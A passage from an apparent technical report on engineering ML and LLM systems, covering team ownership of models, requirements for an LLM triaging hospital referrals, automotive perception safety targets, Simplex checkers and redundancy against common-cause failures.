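In *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues returned to Microsoft to study products that use LLMs. They interviewed 26 people and emailed a survey to 12,878, of whom 332 replied, 182 of them about LLMs. Fewer than 3 percent replied, so the survey's percentages describe only the people who chose to respond.

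Many of the earlier findings still held. Teams argued about what counted as a bug. Engineers treated an evaluation set like a suite of unit tests and wanted every case to pass, whereas one interviewee was content with 63 failures because they revealed the system's limits. Another engineer, on a team with no data scientist, admitted that the team did not know what was going wrong or how to fix it. Responsibility for shared tools was also a problem. One team found two weeks of data missing from its quality dashboard and had to look for someone on the team that ran it. Testing of whole products still lagged behind testing of prompts and models.

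About 36 percent of respondents agreed that their teams lacked proper ways to evaluate LLM features. (Van der Maden and colleagues cite this as the share that had them, which reverses the result.)

Evaluation changes most when a team rents an LLM instead of training its own model. A team that trains a model has to set aside test data and measure the result, but a team that rents one gets a working feature without doing either. *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* names this separation between development and evaluation as a reason teams skip evaluation. Data needs change too. Amershi's respondents worried most about data for building models, whereas the hospital needs no training data, only letters with agreed urgency codes for testing. Since the hospital can launch without these letters, someone has to insist on getting them.

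LLMs also let more people alter a model's behaviour. Retraining the camera network takes specialists and computing time, but any developer with access to the hospital's code can rewrite the LLM's prompt. The model's owner should therefore also own the prompt, and nobody else should be able to change it without the owner's agreement.

It has become harder to decide who should answer an alarm. In *SRE for ML*, a talk on ten years of running machine-learning services at Google, Underwood (2021) listed a blurred boundary between reliability engineers and modelling teams, since a drop in quality might come from the infrastructure, the model or the data. Van der Maden and colleagues found a similar difficulty when they interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025, most of whom used LLMs through a vendor's interface. Teams collected evaluation results but could not tell whether a failure came from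 the prompt, the model or the step that retrieves documents for the model. If an alarm goes only to the prompt's author, that person may keep editing the prompt when the fault is elsewhere.

Microsoft has made clear who can block the release of an LLM feature. Every team needs approval from a Deployment Safety Board before release and again after each significant change, such as a move to another model. Interviewees said that this slowed releases. Nahar and colleagues did not measure whether it prevented harm.

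Ownership has remained unclear even as teams have gained experience with the technology. Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams*, interviewed 12 practitioners at a semiconductor company and identified 16 challenges. The most frequently mentioned was uncertainty over who handled data, models, deployment and monitoring. One participant said some colleagues still thought a learned component could be added to a product like any other feature. Two reported that the people integrating a model sometimes did not read its documentation.

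### A central model team or model engineers in each feature team

A company with few specialists can gather them in one team that serves many products, or place them in the feature teams. *aiSTROM* (2021), a guide to AI strategy, calls the central team a hub and the business units spokes.

A central team makes good use of scarce skills, and its members can check one another's work. It can also build evaluation tools once for everybody. The carmaker has another reason to want a central team. The same camera network may go into several car models, so a weakness found in one matters for all of them.

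A separate AI team is further from the software that uses its model. *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (Stray, Østvold and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at a Norwegian bank and insurer, based on 18 interviews and 10 days of observation in each of two teams between October 2025 and March 2026. A temporary team of seven was building an AI feature into a case-handling tool that a permanent product team owned. The temporary team worked on the feature full time, but the feature was not on the product team's roadmap, so code waited for review. In another case, specialists connected an AI component to an application that advisers used every day, and the advisers noticed disruptions. The product managers had been holding status meetings, but the developers had not talked to each other.

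At one bank, data scientists wrote Python but the production systems ran on Java, so developers had to translate the finished work. In *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software*, a study of talks by industry leaders, Mailach and Siegmund (2023) point out that a team that rewrites a model must then show that the new version keeps the original's properties. For safety assurance, this means that test results for the Python version are not evidence about the Java version until someone has compared the two.

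Engineers inside the feature team avoid most of these delays, but they can end up isolated. The bank was already moving toward this arrangement, and a data scientist joined its product team during the study. At the semiconductor company, which had no central machine-learning team, one data scientist had a workload meant for several people and spent much of the time explaining the basics to colleagues. Another participant said that nobody kept an overall technical view. Nahar and Lewis found data scientists working in isolation even within small single teams, so placing them in the feature team is not enough to prevent it.

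None of these studies compared faults or harm under the two arrangements, and Stray and colleagues finished their study before the bank's handover. The arguments for either arrangement are about delay and misunderstanding. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* describes a mixture, with mixed-skill product teams supported by a platform team. That seems the better choice for a legacy system, because the people who know the old code's assumptions are in the feature team. The carmaker could train the network centrally, put one model engineer in the braking team to take responsibility for evaluation, and keep the release decision outside both teams.

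### Owners for the referral system

The hospital has no model team, because it rents its LLM. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes how, under the EU's AI Act, the organisation that deploys a model becomes accountable for human oversight but usually cannot see the development decisions that the model's behaviour depends on. The vendor can't make the hospital's decisions either, so each of those decisions needs an owner on the hospital's staff.

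| Decision | Owner |
|---|---|
| Requirement: which letters are urgent, and how many of them the system may miss | Consultant in charge of referrals |
| Data: which past letters to test on, and their correct codes | Senior triage nurse |
| Model: which LLM version and prompt to use | Model engineer in the records team |
| Calling code: what to do with a reply that is late, empty or not a valid code | Lead developer of the records system |
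| Release: whether a version may handle real letters | Clinical safety officer, who does not report to the project's manager |
| Alarms: who investigates a sudden fall in urgent codes | Records support desk, which can call in the engineer or the developer |
| Switch-off: when to send every letter to the nurse's queue | Booking manager on duty, without needing permission |

The clinical safety officer's approval is an internal decision and doesn't replace independent assessment of the safety case. The booking manager's authority also depends on staffing. If a nurse needs two minutes per letter, 2,000 letters a week take about 67 hours, nearly two full-time jobs. Unless the hospital has staffed those hours, the manager will hesitate to use the switch.

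The records team also has to change what it means by "done". At the Norwegian bank, developers considered a task done when data moved through the system, while data scientists thought that was when to start asking whether a result of, say, 95 percent was good enough. The hospital can answer that question only by checking the results against the consultant's requirement, because overall accuracy doesn't show how many urgent letters the LLM misses. The team should call the feature done when the nurse's test letters exist, the safety officer has accepted the results, the support desk knows what to do with an alarm, and the booking manager has tried the switch. Changing the LLM version or the prompt reopens the task.

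## Writing requirements for learned behaviour

The consultant who owns the hospital's requirement can write down which letters the LLM has to handle, which mistakes do the most harm, how often each mistake may happen, which letters the team must test on, and when the LLM has to leave a letter to the nurse. The consultant can't write rules that sort every letter correctly. If anyone could, a programmer would code them and the hospital wouldn't need an LLM.

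*Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports Berry's view that a model's specification consists of the measures for judging it, the acceptable values of those measures and the facts about its use that justify the values. The acceptable values are hard to set early. The template in *Towards Perspective-Based Specification of Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) flags model performance as something a team may be able to settle only after experimenting with the data. But a team that sets its target after seeing the first results may adopt whatever the model achieved. The consultant can avoid this by fixing the tolerable harm first and using experiments only to test whether a model can stay within it.

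### The operating domain

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, the British standards body, works through most of these steps for a network that finds stop signs for an autonomous vehicle. Hawkins distinguishes the *semantic* input space, which is the world the car drives in, with its roads, weather and light, from the *syntactic* input space, which is the data that reaches the network, such as the size and resolution of each image. Developers refine both as they learn which features affect the output.

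Software can check syntactic conditions directly. In Hawkins' design, a step before the network can reject an image that is too dark or has dead pixels, and the car can then move to a safe state. Semantic conditions are harder to enforce. The carmaker's domain of "town streets by day or under street lighting, at up to 60 km/h" is useful only if the car can detect when it has left that domain, so the engineers should tie each condition to something the car measures, such as speed, light level or map position. The hospital might limit its domain to typed letters in English about adult patients, and a scanned handwritten letter would then go straight to the nurse.

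An error rate also depends on how often each condition occurs. O'Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, calculates the failure rate for a whole domain by multiplying the rate in each condition by that condition's likelihood and adding the results. Suppose the carmaker's network misses 0.5 percent of pedestrians by day and 4 percent under street lighting. If 90 percent of encounters happen by day, it misses 0.85 percent overall and meets a 1 percent target. In a northern winter, with half the encounters after dark, the same network misses 2.25 percent. The carmaker should therefore set a separate target for each condition, because the network can meet an overall target while missing too many pedestrians at night.

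### From a safety goal to targets for the network

Developers have to rank errors before setting limits on them. For the stop-sign network, a missed sign could send the car into a junction, while a false detection could make it stop without reason and cause a rear-end collision. Hawkins sets a requirement for each, and a third for signs detected in the wrong place, because a car on a motorway should not brake for a sign on the exit road.

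A safety analysis of the whole vehicle sets how many stop signs the system may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins does not specify the number. If it were one, and the car passed 200 stop signs in that distance, the system could miss 0.5 percent of signs. However, each sign appears in many video frames, and the braking software can wait for several detections before acting. The system's architect therefore works out how many frames need a detection, and how far away the car must detect the sign, given its top speed and its worst braking on a bad road.

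Hawkins arrives at these requirements:

- The network detects a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95 percent of frames where the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- Detected signs are within 1.2 metres of their true position.

A network can meet the 95 percent limit and still miss one stop sign in twenty completely. If each sign is in view for equally long, a network that detects 95 percent of signs in every frame and never detects the rest meets the limit, as does one that detects every sign in 95 percent of its frames. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, because a branch that hides a sign in one frame usually hides it in the next. The carmaker's requirement should therefore also limit the share of pedestrians that the network fails to detect in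 time, not only the share of frames.

The wording on false detections is ambiguous. It probably means that the network must correctly report no sign in more than 99 percent of frames, but a developer could read it as a limit on how confident a false report may be. Under the first reading, a camera taking 30 frames a second could still produce a false sign every three or four seconds. That is safe only if the braking software ignores isolated detections, and the engineers should record that assumption beside the requirement.

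Developers next turn the safety requirements into a measure they can use in training. Hawkins chooses *mean average precision*, a score that combines the share of real signs found, the share of detections that are real, and how well each predicted box overlaps the true one. The network must score at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. A single score makes models easy to compare, but a model with many misses and few false detections can score the same as one with few misses and many false detections. Hawkins accepts that the team must justify 0.90 against all three safety requirements, which includes converting metres on the road into overlap between boxes. The carmaker could avoid some of this work by keeping separate limits on misses and false detections.

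*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for its components. It argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but hand control back to the driver on request. The BSI example is open to the same criticism because it gives a precise figure of 0.90 but not the number of misses on which that figure rests.

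### How many urgent letters the LLM may miss

The hospital's consultant first ranks the errors by severity. An urgent letter coded 4 is the worst error, because the patient may wait for months. An urgent letter coded 2 is less serious, and a routine letter coded 1 takes an appointment that an urgent patient might need. For the main target, the consultant counts an urgent letter as a miss if it gets any code other than 1.

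The hospital receives 60 urgent letters a week, or 3,120 a year. Suppose the consultant and the clinical safety officer decide that at most 12 missed letters a year may get past every check. A nurse skims all letters coded 2 to 4 the next day, and the team assumes that the nurse catches 80 percent of the LLM's misses. The number left is:

urgent letters × LLM's miss rate × (1 − nurse's catch rate)

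Setting this to 12 gives a permitted miss rate of 12 ÷ (3,120 × 0.2), or 1.9 percent. At that rate, the LLM misses 60 urgent letters a year and the nurse catches 48 of them, leaving 12.

The 80 percent is a guess about a person, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share the nurse actually catches | Missed letters left per year if the LLM misses 1.9% | Miss rate that would keep the total at 12 |
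|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 3.8% |
| 80% | 12 | 1.9% |
| 60% | 24 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 30 | 0.8% |
| None | 60 | 0.4% |

If the nurse catches 60 percent instead of 80, twice as many urgent letters are missed, even though the LLM performs as required. A small error in the assumed catch rate matters most when that rate is high. If the assumed rate is 95 percent, the LLM could miss 7.7 percent of urgent letters, and a nurse who caught only 90 percent would let through twice the tolerable number.

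The nurse's catch rate will probably be lower than the team first measures. The nurse skims about 1,940 letters a week, and only about one in every 1,700 is an urgent letter that the LLM missed, so attention is likely to slip. At 30 seconds a letter, the job takes 16 hours, so the nurse may hurry. The letters the LLM misses are also probably the vaguely worded ones, which are hard for a nurse too. If the team measures the catch rate on clearly written urgent letters, the result will be too high. The team needs to measure the share the nurse catches *among letters the LLM got wrong*.

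The cautious choice is to assume that the nurse's check has a catch rate of 50 percent and to require a miss rate of no more than 0.8 percent from the LLM. To meet this stricter limit, the LLM may have to code more letters as urgent or pass more to the nurse. The team should record the assumed catch rate as a requirement on the nurse's check, assign it an owner and measure it regularly, because the LLM's target depends on it.

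The consultant also has to say whether 12 misses a year is an average or a maximum. If misses occur independently at an average of 12 a year, about one year in sixteen will have 18 or more. Showing that an LLM meets a limit this low takes many urgent test letters, so the figure determines much of the cost of testing.

### Requirements for the data

Hawkins groups data requirements under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign, and sets aside a fifth of the images in each class for internal testing. Its five requirements and their checks are as follows.

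| Data requirement | How the team checked or met it |
|---|---|
| Images represent what the vehicle's own camera will produce | The images came from a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | The team removed signs that do not apply in the UK |
| Each labelled box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Labellers received training, and the team checked random samples |
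| Every sign in the UK regulations has an equal number of samples | The team merged scarce wildlife warnings into one class and dropped surplus speed-limit signs |
| Samples cover every viable combination of the listed conditions | The team found too little heavy rain and added synthetic images |

An assessor can easily repeat the checks on labelling and resolution. Merging the wildlife signs is more doubtful, because it changes the requirement instead of meeting it. The change hardly matters for stop signs, but the team should have reworded the requirement to match the data.

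Meeting the last requirement could take much more data than it seems. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. Covering them for all 43 classes would take more than 74,000 images, which is more than the whole collection contains. Many combinations can't occur or hardly matter, so the amount of data the team needs depends on which ones count as "viable". The team can't check the requirement without a list of those combinations.

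People outside the development team built a separate set of verification images that included extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as fog and a partly hidden sign in low light. The team then increased artificial haze step by step and found that the chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The stated aim was for the network to be no worse in fog than a competent human driver, but Hawkins gives no human score for comparison and doesn't say whether 0.5 corresponds to medium or high fog in the list of conditions.

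Even so, the fog limit is useful, because ISO/PAS 8800 tells developers to report any part of the input space where the network fails its requirements, and the vehicle's engineers can then narrow the operating domain. Hawkins suggests requiring the system to work only up to a certain level of fog. Under the standard, developers also derive requirements from insufficiencies that engineers discover in operation, as Abbaspour and colleagues note, so the list of requirements can grow after release.

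The hospital rents a trained model, so its data requirements concern test letters. These letters should come from recent months and cover every clinic and the main kinds of referrer. Two clinicians should code each letter separately and record any disagreement, since the rheumatologists in Roberts' study often differed by one category. The team also needs written coding instructions, such as whether to judge a letter only on what the referrer wrote. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) warns that vague specifications of data and labels make safety-critical software harder to verify, which would also be true here. The requirements should also set access rights and retention periods, because the letters contain patients' medical details.

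### Output form and sources for an LLM

An LLM can reply with any text, so the hospital has to specify the form of the reply. The reply might have to contain a code from 1 to 4 or the word "nurse", followed by the sentence from the letter that supports the choice. Ordinary software can check every reply and send any that don't match this form to the nurse's queue. A reply in the right form can still contain the wrong code, so the form needs a requirement separate from the one for the miss rate.

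The LLM must use only the letter and the hospital's current triage guideline as sources. Otherwise, it might rely on an older guideline that it absorbed in training, or supply a symptom that the referrer never mentioned. Software can check part of this by searching the letter for the supporting sentence, which catches invented text but not a misreading of real text. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019) adds that a specification should name any personal characteristics that a model must not use. The hospital could test for this by changing only the patient's ethnicity in a letter and comparing the codes.

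A prompt is a poor substitute for a requirements document, because models do not reliably meet requirements that the prompt omits. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a task. In 41 percent of cases, the models met an omitted requirement at least 98 percent of the time. For conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather where it matters, this happened in only 23 percent of cases. When the researchers moved to another version of a model, compliance was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20 percent for omitted requirements as for stated ones.

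Putting every requirement in the prompt did not solve the problem. Performance fell by as much as 19 percent as the researchers added requirements, because the models struggled to follow many instructions at once. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may cope with longer lists. It is still sensible to keep the full list in a separate document, test all of it, and put in the prompt only what the LLM needs to be told. Yang and colleagues' tool for choosing which requirements to state did this and produced prompts 43 percent shorter.

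### When the LLM must decline to answer

*Abstention* means declining to give an answer. The hospital should require it when a letter lacks the information needed to choose a code, for example when a page is missing or the referrer describes a lump without saying how long it has been there. An LLM will usually produce a code for such a letter anyway, and the booking staff can't tell that code from a well-founded one.

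Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, contains 3,000 factual questions in fields that include health and law. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported a rate of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

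The rate covers only the questions a model failed to get right, so the number of wrong answers also depends on how much the model knows:

| Model | Correct answers per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | 50% | about 17 |

The last column is calculated from the other two, and the 65 from Claude's published net score of 48 (correct answers minus wrong ones). Claude gives the most correct answers and by far the most wrong ones. A hospital that compared these models on accuracy alone would choose Claude, but Argon's tendency to decline might be more useful for letters that a nurse could handle instead.

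A newer version may also guess more. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59 percent, up from its predecessor's 50 percent, although its overall score rose by 5 points. These figures come from tests of factual recall and don't predict how often a model would guess an urgency code when given the letter, so the hospital has to measure that on its own letters.

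An instruction to "say if you are unsure" is not enough to stop a model from guessing. *AbstentionBench* (Bell, 2025) tested 20 LLMs on 20 data sets that included questions with missing details, false premises or no known answer. A carefully written system prompt (standing instructions to the model) increased abstention but did not fix the problem, and extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24 percent on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often carry an internal signal that a problem has no solution but still fail to decline. Both studies predate the current models, but the autumn 2026 figures show that models still guess.

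The hospital therefore needs two limits on the share of letters the LLM sends to the nurse. The LLM must send at least 95 percent of a set of test letters with essential information removed. It may send at most 5 percent of ordinary letters, or about 100 a week, which take the nurse a little over three hours at two minutes each. Without the second limit, an LLM could meet every other target by coding no letters.

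### Is the data set already the specification?

Some engineers would say that most written requirements for learned behaviour are unnecessary because the data already defines the behaviour. O'Brien's slides state that training data specifies what an AI model does. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) describes a data set as, to some extent, an "enumerated" version of the specification that lists inputs with their correct outputs. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* reports that teams building LLM products increasingly encode requirements directly as reference data sets, scoring rules and thresholds, and run these checks throughout the system's life.

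The argument has some force, because nobody can define "pedestrian" as precisely as thousands of labelled images do, and a computer can test a model against those images in minutes. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) concludes that engineers must treat the data set as part of the specification and hold it to the same standards of correctness and completeness.

The dataset can't be the whole specification, though. Two networks can give the same output for every image in the set but different outputs for a person in a dark coat who isn't in it, and the data gives no way to decide between them. Labels don't show that missing a pedestrian is worse than braking for a shadow, or how many misses are tolerable. The data may also contain accidental patterns, like the scanner numbers that predicted cancer, with nothing to mark them as irrelevant. And if an urgent letter in the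 hospital's set has the code 3, the set alone can't show whether a clinician chose that code for a reason or by mistake. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* itself requires the team to check every input and output against the specification before training, which requires a specification outside the data.

Written requirements also have limits. The consultant may recognise a worrying letter from a combination of small details that no guideline lists, so the requirement can only limit how often the LLM departs from that judgement. Where clinicians disagree, a very strict target mostly measures agreement with whichever clinicians the team used as the reference. The list of operating conditions contains only what somebody thought of, so a carmaker that never considered electric scooters will have no requirement or images for them.

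The hospital needs both the written requirement and the coded letters, and they will eventually conflict. If a new guideline reclassifies a symptom as urgent, hundreds of old test letters will have the wrong code, and an LLM that follows the guideline will fail the test. The consultant has to decide which of the two is right, and the triage nurse then has to recode the letters before anyone runs the test again.

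## Limiting the harm a wrong output can do

The hospital's consultant has accepted that the LLM will miss some urgent letters, and the carmaker knows its network will miss some pedestrians. The consequences of each miss depend on the software around the learned component. Engineers can write most of that software conventionally and test it with existing methods.

A sensible designer starts by giving the learned component as little power as possible and gives it more only if the result isn't useful enough.

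### Advice only

The component has the least control when it only advises a person, who decides. The hospital's program could show the LLM's suggested code beside each letter and leave the nurse to enter the final one. The carmaker could use the camera only to sound a warning.

A wrong output then does harm only if somebody acts on it, but a nurse whose attention has slipped may do so. Some failures, such as a warning that never sounds, also leave the person nothing to reject. If the nurse reads every letter properly, the hospital saves almost none of the 67 hours a week that the LLM was supposed to free.

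### Bounded commands

The next option is to let the component act, but only within limits that ordinary code enforces. Suppose the carmaker lets the camera alone command a deceleration of at most 3.5 m/s², about half that of an emergency stop. If the network mistakes a shadow for a person, the lorry driver behind has more time to react. The drawback is that the car needs about 40 metres to stop from 60 km/h, instead of about 20 metres when braking at 7 m/s².

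Comma.ai sells a windscreen device with cameras that plugs into an existing car's control network. Its openpilot software can steer, accelerate and brake, with limits on each so that the driver has time to take over. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes comma's statement that openpilot limits how hard it can brake. The company also warns that its cruise control may perform worse when a vehicle in the same lane is stationary.

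On 21 September 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation (PE26007) of crashes of that kind, covering about 30,000 comma devices. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the agency lists five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles. Three people died in two of the crashes, and 11 others were injured in four. NHTSA's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles".

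The inquiry is open and has made no finding. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) points out that a device that was switched on may not have been controlling the car, and on some models the factory cruise control still does the braking. In one fatal crash, a Toyota in Louisiana hit a stopped emergency vehicle. Comma says in its report that the device appears to have been running third-party software, which IT之家 identifies as FrogPilot, a modified version of openpilot. NHTSA also plans to evaluate the safeguards around the system, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths*.

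Whatever NHTSA concludes, limits on commands would not have prevented a failure to brake. Software that doesn't detect a stopped car commands no braking, which is within any upper limit. If the software detects the car late, the limit makes matters worse by restricting braking.

Engineers can also let a learned component change a command in only one direction. If the camera can add braking but can't cancel or delay the radar's, then when the camera misses a pedestrian, the car still brakes as it did before the camera was fitted. Similarly, the hospital could let the LLM raise a letter's urgency above the referrer's rating but send any proposed reduction to the nurse. This restriction takes little effort to add and is easy to test, but when the learned component misses something, people are only as well protected as they were under the old system, so it doesn't help a pedestrian whom the radar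 also misses.

### A checker with a fallback

To catch a missing command, the system needs a second part that can tell when the car ought to be braking. The *Simplex* pattern provides one. Lui Sha, a computer scientist, devised it for control systems, and Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper on which Sha is a co-author, describe how it works. A complex component that nobody can verify does the normal work, and a simple one that engineers can verify stands by. In each cycle:

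1. The complex component proposes an action.
2. The checker tests whether that action is safe in the present state.
3. If it is, the system carries it out.
4. If it isn't, the system carries out the fallback action instead.

The checker has to intervene while the fallback can still work. Engineers therefore define a set of states from which the fallback always has a safe action, and show that this action leads to another state in the set. A car heading for a wall 10 metres away at 60 km/h is outside the set because it cannot brake in time, so the checker has to act before the car reaches that state.

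An earlier design, Perception Simplex, applies this to obstacles. Its checker is a conventional program that groups the points measured by a lidar, a laser distance sensor. The checker is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program's settings. Suppose *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.5 metres. The checker is then certain to detect a child 1.1 metres tall from 30 metres away. A car travelling at 60 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds needs about 25 metres to stop, so it can stop in time. The checker is certain to detect a toddler 0.9 metres tall only within 20 metres, so the car would have to stay below about 53 km/h to stop in time. The guarantee therefore holds only below a certain speed, and engineers can write that limit into the operating domain.

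This pattern is hard to apply to the carmaker's braking function because braking and not braking can each be unsafe. The engineers have to decide which error the checker guards against and how it may respond.

No simple program can verify the hospital's urgency codes. The rule about sudden loss of vision catches only the symptoms somebody listed, but it's still worth having because it takes little work to add and a needless referral to the nurse does little harm. The hospital could add a detector of unfamiliar inputs, though such detectors are often learned components too. The fallback also has to work when the calling code itself fails. This code failed at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025, when an oversized data file for a bot-detection model crashed the software that read it.

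### When the checker may use the learned output

Simple checkers tend to be overcautious. Perception Simplex can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it may stop the car for something parked in the next lane. The learned component detects lanes, but safety engineers normally forbid a checker to use that information, because the checker could then repeat the mistakes it is meant to catch.

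Bansal and colleagues work out when an exception is acceptable. They draw the software as a graph in which an arrow runs from each function to those that depend on it. Whether the checker may use a learned function depends on where that function lies relative to the obstacle detector it guards:

| Position of the learned function | Example | May the checker use it? |
|---|---|---|
| No path to or from the obstacle detector | Lane detection | Yes |
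| Feeds the obstacle detector | Image preparation | No, because one fault could mislead both |
| Depends on the obstacle detector | Route planning | No, because it creates a loop that their analysis doesn't cover |

They prove that the old guarantee still holds when the checker uses lane detection. If the obstacle detector fails and lane detection is right, the fault can't cause a collision. But the new design is less safe than the old one when both fail. Suppose a lane fault has a 50 percent chance of causing a failure directly and a 50 percent chance of misleading the checker, and an unguarded obstacle fault has a 50 percent chance of causing a failure. By their formulas, when both fail, the system fails in 75 percent of cases with no checker, 50 percent with the old checker, and 62.5 percent with the new one. They say the guarantee doesn't cover this case. That is true of both designs,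 but the old checker would have stopped some cars that the new one doesn't.

Their definition of independence is also weaker than it sounds, because it rules out a path between the two functions but allows both to depend on a third. Lane and obstacle detection use the same sensor data, so glare that hides an obstacle may also hide the lane markings. The proof gives no estimate of how often that happens, and the experiments are based on the assumption that it never does.

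They tested the idea in the CARLA driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of design and scene, and made the learned component miss a stationary obstacle in every run. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned component alone crashed every time, while both designs with a checker stopped in time. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, there were no crashes, but the car finished its route in 10 percent of runs with the old checker and 70 percent with the new one, which eased off the throttle instead of braking.

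The new design has a second link. Before intervening, the checker uses it to report which rule a plan would break and to request another plan. The learned driver in CARLA could not accept such requests, so the team tested this link in a different simulator, nuPlan, where the car got past the obstacle and finished in 29 of 39 runs. The team did not test the two links together.

These results are good evidence that the logic works, but the simulations had clear daylight, working sensors and no traffic, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform on real streets. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles stand still, or at least don't approach the car, so it doesn't cover the carmaker's main case of a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The authors regard crossing traffic as an open problem.

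### Redundant channels and ASIL decomposition

A checker usually does less than the component it guards, but engineers can also build two full channels, each able to do the job alone. Under ISO 26262, such a design can use ASIL decomposition, which divides a safety requirement between redundant parts and lets each carry a lower grade. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the two grades have to add up to the original.

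The carmaker rated hard braking for a shadow at ASIL C. It could split that requirement into B and A, or into C and QM (ordinary quality management). The second split suits a learned component, because the conventional part has to meet the full ASIL C requirement and the network needs only QM for this hazard. The conventional part here would be the radar code, which would block hard braking unless the radar also detects something in the way. Tests of the combined system still have to meet ASIL C.

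Each of the two parts must be able to satisfy the requirement alone, and no single cause may make both fail. For the missed pedestrian, rated ASIL B, the radar fails the first condition because it misses people, which is why the carmaker added the camera. The carmaker would need another sensor that detects pedestrians well, such as a thermal camera.

Reducing one of the two hazards tends to increase the other. Suppose the camera misses 1 percent of pedestrians, the radar misses 10 percent, and their misses are unrelated.

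| Rule for hard braking | Pedestrians missed | Effect on false braking |
|---|---|---|
| Camera decides alone | 1% | Every false detection by the camera brakes the car |
| Both must agree | 10.9% | Only a false detection by both at once brakes the car |
| Either is enough | 0.1% | A false detection by either one brakes the car |

The radar check that gave the network its QM rating for false braking is the rule in the second row. With that check, the car would miss almost eleven times as many pedestrians as it would with the camera alone. A reasonable compromise is to brake gently when one channel reports a person and hard when both do. The engineers then have to show that gentle braking starts early enough to help.

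*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes building redundancy into the learned component. Separate networks process camera and lidar data and feed one shared internal representation, so if one sensor fails, the other still supplies information. The paper compares this to ASIL decomposition, but the channels meet in a shared network, and a fault there affects both. In the implementation it outlines, the software merges the lidar's depth data with the camera image before a single network reads the result, so the channels are separate for even less of the processing. The paper presents a concept without experiments and leaves the verification of independence to later work, so an assessor would have little reason to accept the design as two independent channels.

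### How shared failures defeat redundancy

A second channel helps mainly if it fails at different times from the first. If two detectors each miss 1 percent of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a common cause, such as low sun that blinds both. That cause alone makes both miss 0.1 percent of pedestrians. Each detector misses another 0.9 percent for reasons of its own, and these misses coincide by chance in 0.009 × 0.009 of cases. The total rate of joint misses is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 930, which is nearly eleven times what it would be if all misses were independent.

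| Share of each detector's misses with a common cause | Pedestrians that both miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

In the 10 percent row, the common cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of the joint misses. Even if engineers eliminated all other misses from both detectors, the joint miss rate would fall only to 1 in 1,000, so they would do better to look for what the detectors share.

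Two networks trained on the same images will probably make many of the same mistakes, even if their designs differ, because those images include few dark coats. Dirt on a windscreen can obscure the view of both cameras behind it. Bansal and colleagues make the same point about running duplicate copies of learned components, and recommend using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. Radar and cameras fail for different reasons in darkness, though neither can detect a pedestrian behind a parked van. A second LLM checking the hospital's first would have been trained on much of the same public text, and the vaguely worded letters would be hard for both to interpret.

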